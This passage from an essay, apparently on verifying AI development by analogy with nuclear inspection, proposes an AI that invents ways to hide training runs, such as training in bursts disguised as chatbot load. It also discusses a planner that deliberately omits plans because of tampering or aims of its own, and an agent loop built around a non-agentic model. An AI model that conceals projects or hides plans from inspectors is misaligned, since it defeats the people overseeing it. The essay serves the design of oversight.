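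The most useful lesson for AI is to improve detection early. Allison and Herzog find that when hiding improves quickly, upgrading detection two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade. Nuclear detection has tended to improve after a crisis, as when inspectors gained new powers after the discoveries in Iraq. An AI inspectorate that waited for a similar crisis before improving its detection might be too late.

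The ceiling on hiding may not carry over to AI projects. It represents material limits that no design can remove, such as how much uranium a plant can process. AI projects are similarly limited by the number of chips they need, but better algorithms keep lowering that number.

### Keeping the planner away from the controls

Allison and Herzog recommend a permanent effort to imagine new routes to a secret weapon and rapidly upgrade detection to cover them. An AI system could do some of the imagining. One design would split the guardian's work between an AI that invents hypothetical covert projects on request, a separate detector that takes measurements, and people who decide how to respond. Only the inventing AI would need strategic intelligence, and it would have no access to sensors and no power to act.

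Suppose inspectors ask a separate AI system how a company could hide a training run in a declared data centre, and it suggests training in short bursts while a chatbot service is busy. Engineers then try this on their own chips, record the power use and add the recordings to the detector's examples. The detector can now recognise this disguise without any model of the company's intentions. Gargiulo and Kulp did similar work by hand when they recorded four disguises, and their classifier performed worst on an unfamiliar one. A system that proposed hundreds of disguises should leave fewer that are unfamiliar to the detector.

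Testing the suggestions also helps with the air conditioner problem. The engineers may not understand from a description why a disguise would work, but they can try it and see whether the detector misses it. Plans such as a ten-year scheme to build an underground site are harder to test this way.

The ability to model a plan can't be separated from the ability to make one, because a system that can predict an expert concealer's next step can also recommend that step to a concealer. A state that stole the system, or bought a similar one, could use it to plan its own project. The list of good hiding methods would also be valuable, so the inspectorate would have to guard both the system and the list closely.

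Modelling a plan is still different from pursuing it. A historian can reconstruct how Iraq disguised its orders for magnet parts without trying to build a bomb. An AI system that answers one question, keeps no memory of it and has no network connection can't carry out a plan that takes months. Turchin lists "no agency" among the ways to limit an AI, meaning that it doesn't exist as an agent separate from people. But this limit depends partly on how people use the system. Somebody could write a program that carries out each answer and feeds the result back as the next question, and the AI and the program together would pursue the plan.

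A subtler danger is that the system might leave out the plan that matters, because a state had tampered with it or training had given it aims of its own. Inspectors can't find a missing plan by checking the listed ones, just as random visits to listed sites can't reveal an unlisted site. They can test for omissions by asking human teams to devise violations independently. If the system had listed 18 of the teams' 20 plans, its list would probably cover most of what people can think of. The test wouldn't show whether the list was missing plans that only a more capable AI could devise. Using several systems from rival developers would make deliberate omissions harder, though systems trained on similar data may share gaps.

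Officials should also avoid using the inventing system to judge individual cases. An imaginative enough planner can invent a guilty explanation for almost any set of facts, as the CIA did when it treated the rockets as a cover story for Iraq's tubes. If officials asked whether a particular cold store could be a secret laboratory, the system could always come up with a way for it to be one. It is more useful before an investigation, when engineers can turn its ideas into measurable tests that an innocent site would pass.

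### Anticipation as a service

A forecasting bot could predict events without acting on them. It would answer questions about the future only with probabilities, and people would make every decision. Its value to an inspectorate would depend on how well it could forecast something that a government was trying to hide.

Some public questions resemble detecting a covert project because they concern governments that hide their intentions. "Will India test a nuclear device before July 1998?" would have been a good question for a forecasting bot. The BJP's manifesto would have justified assigning a substantial probability to a test, but not predicting its date.

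Most forecasting questions are easier than detecting a covert project in one important way, because nobody is planting evidence to mislead the forecaster. A concealer who knows that inspectors rely on a bot can test false stories on a similar bot until one works. The experiments with deception games suggest that this weakness is real, since a model that had learned to catch AI-generated liars lost much of its advantage when the liars were people.

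Forecasters also get better because they find out whether they were right. Public questions usually have a known answer within weeks or months. If a bot gives a 1% chance that a country has a covert project, and the country has one that nobody ever finds, the bot will appear to have made an excellent forecast. An inspectorate could provide some of the missing feedback by having a team hide mock violations and asking the bots for probabilities before revealing the answers. This would measure the bots' skill against that team, but a concealer's AI might be much better at hiding.

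Inspectors can use forecasts without depending on them. In the earlier example with ten possible sites and two visits a month, a forecast could choose one site and a random draw could choose the other from the remaining nine. If the concealer fooled the forecaster every time, the chance of visiting the right site within a year would be about 76%, down from 93% with two random visits. If the forecaster were right just a fifth of the time, the chance would be about 98%.
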